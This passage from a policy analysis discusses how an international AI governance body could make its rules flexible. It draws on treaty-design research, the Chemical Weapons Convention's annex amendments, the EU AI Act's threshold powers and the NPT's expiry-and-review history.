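Thresholds and duties are harder to revise than reports, because governments have to agree to them. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), by Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal, argues that governments choose rules to suit the problem they face. It says they prefer flexible rules when they don't know how the world will change, because a fixed rule might later seriously harm their interests.

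Suppose a government expects to gain 10 units from a fixed safety rule in four out of five equally likely futures, but to lose 50 in the fifth. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so it refuses to sign the treaty. If the treaty lets it suspend the rule in the fifth future and lose only 5, the expected value becomes 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and it signs.

The other members gain a signatory, but its promise is weaker because the government will now suspend the rule whenever the burden of complying exceeds 5. That might happen during the emergency the treaty was meant for. Making the rule harder to suspend makes the promise more reliable but discourages governments from joining. An AI body could make its tests easy to revise and the duty to warn other members hard to escape, since a warning takes little effort and is useless if it is optional.

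Flexible rules may do little to help the body survive. Debre and Dijkstra found that withdrawal clauses, amendment clauses and loosely worded mandates had no significant effect on survival. But only about a quarter of the organisations lacked withdrawal or amendment clauses, so there was little variation to study. They also measured only survival, and a body could easily survive with outdated thresholds.

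Treaties often put technical details in an annex that members can change without ratifying a new treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this with its lists of controlled chemicals. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents to the strictest list, and the change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. This was quick for a treaty, but a measure that doubled every 3.6 months would have grown 47-fold in that time. Annexes would suit lists of dangerous capabilities better than numbers that need constant revision.

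Members could let the secretariat change thresholds itself. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a similar power over the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training calculations, and the European Parliament and member governments normally have three months to object. An AI body's secretariat might be allowed to raise or lower a threshold by up to a factor of two each quarter, just enough to match a measure growing 1.8 times a quarter, and the change would stand unless members voted it down.

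Governments may resist this, because any change could alter what they or their companies must do. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal expect uncertainty to make governments want more control over an institution as well as more flexible rules. Limiting the size of each change would partly address that concern. Members could also let the secretariat adjust the thresholds for warnings but keep control of any threshold that could lead to a model's suspension.

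An expiry date reassures governments by limiting how long a mistake can last. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, with a review conference every five years. In 1995, after seeing how it worked, members extended it indefinitely. A short expiry date for a whole AI body would be risky, since one large member could demand concessions for renewing it and good staff might not want to join. Letting individual tests and working groups expire after two or three years unless members renewed them would be safer. The organisation would continue, but its staff would regularly have to justify their work.

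Founders could save the most time by placing the body inside an existing organisation, as the IEA's founders did with the OECD. But the host's problems can then affect the new body. A small AI office that relied on the UN's regular budget, for example, would now be competing for money with programmes that had just lost posts. An AI body's members would need to control its budget, as the IEA's members do, and to keep its money in a separate account that the host could not use to cover its own shortfalls.
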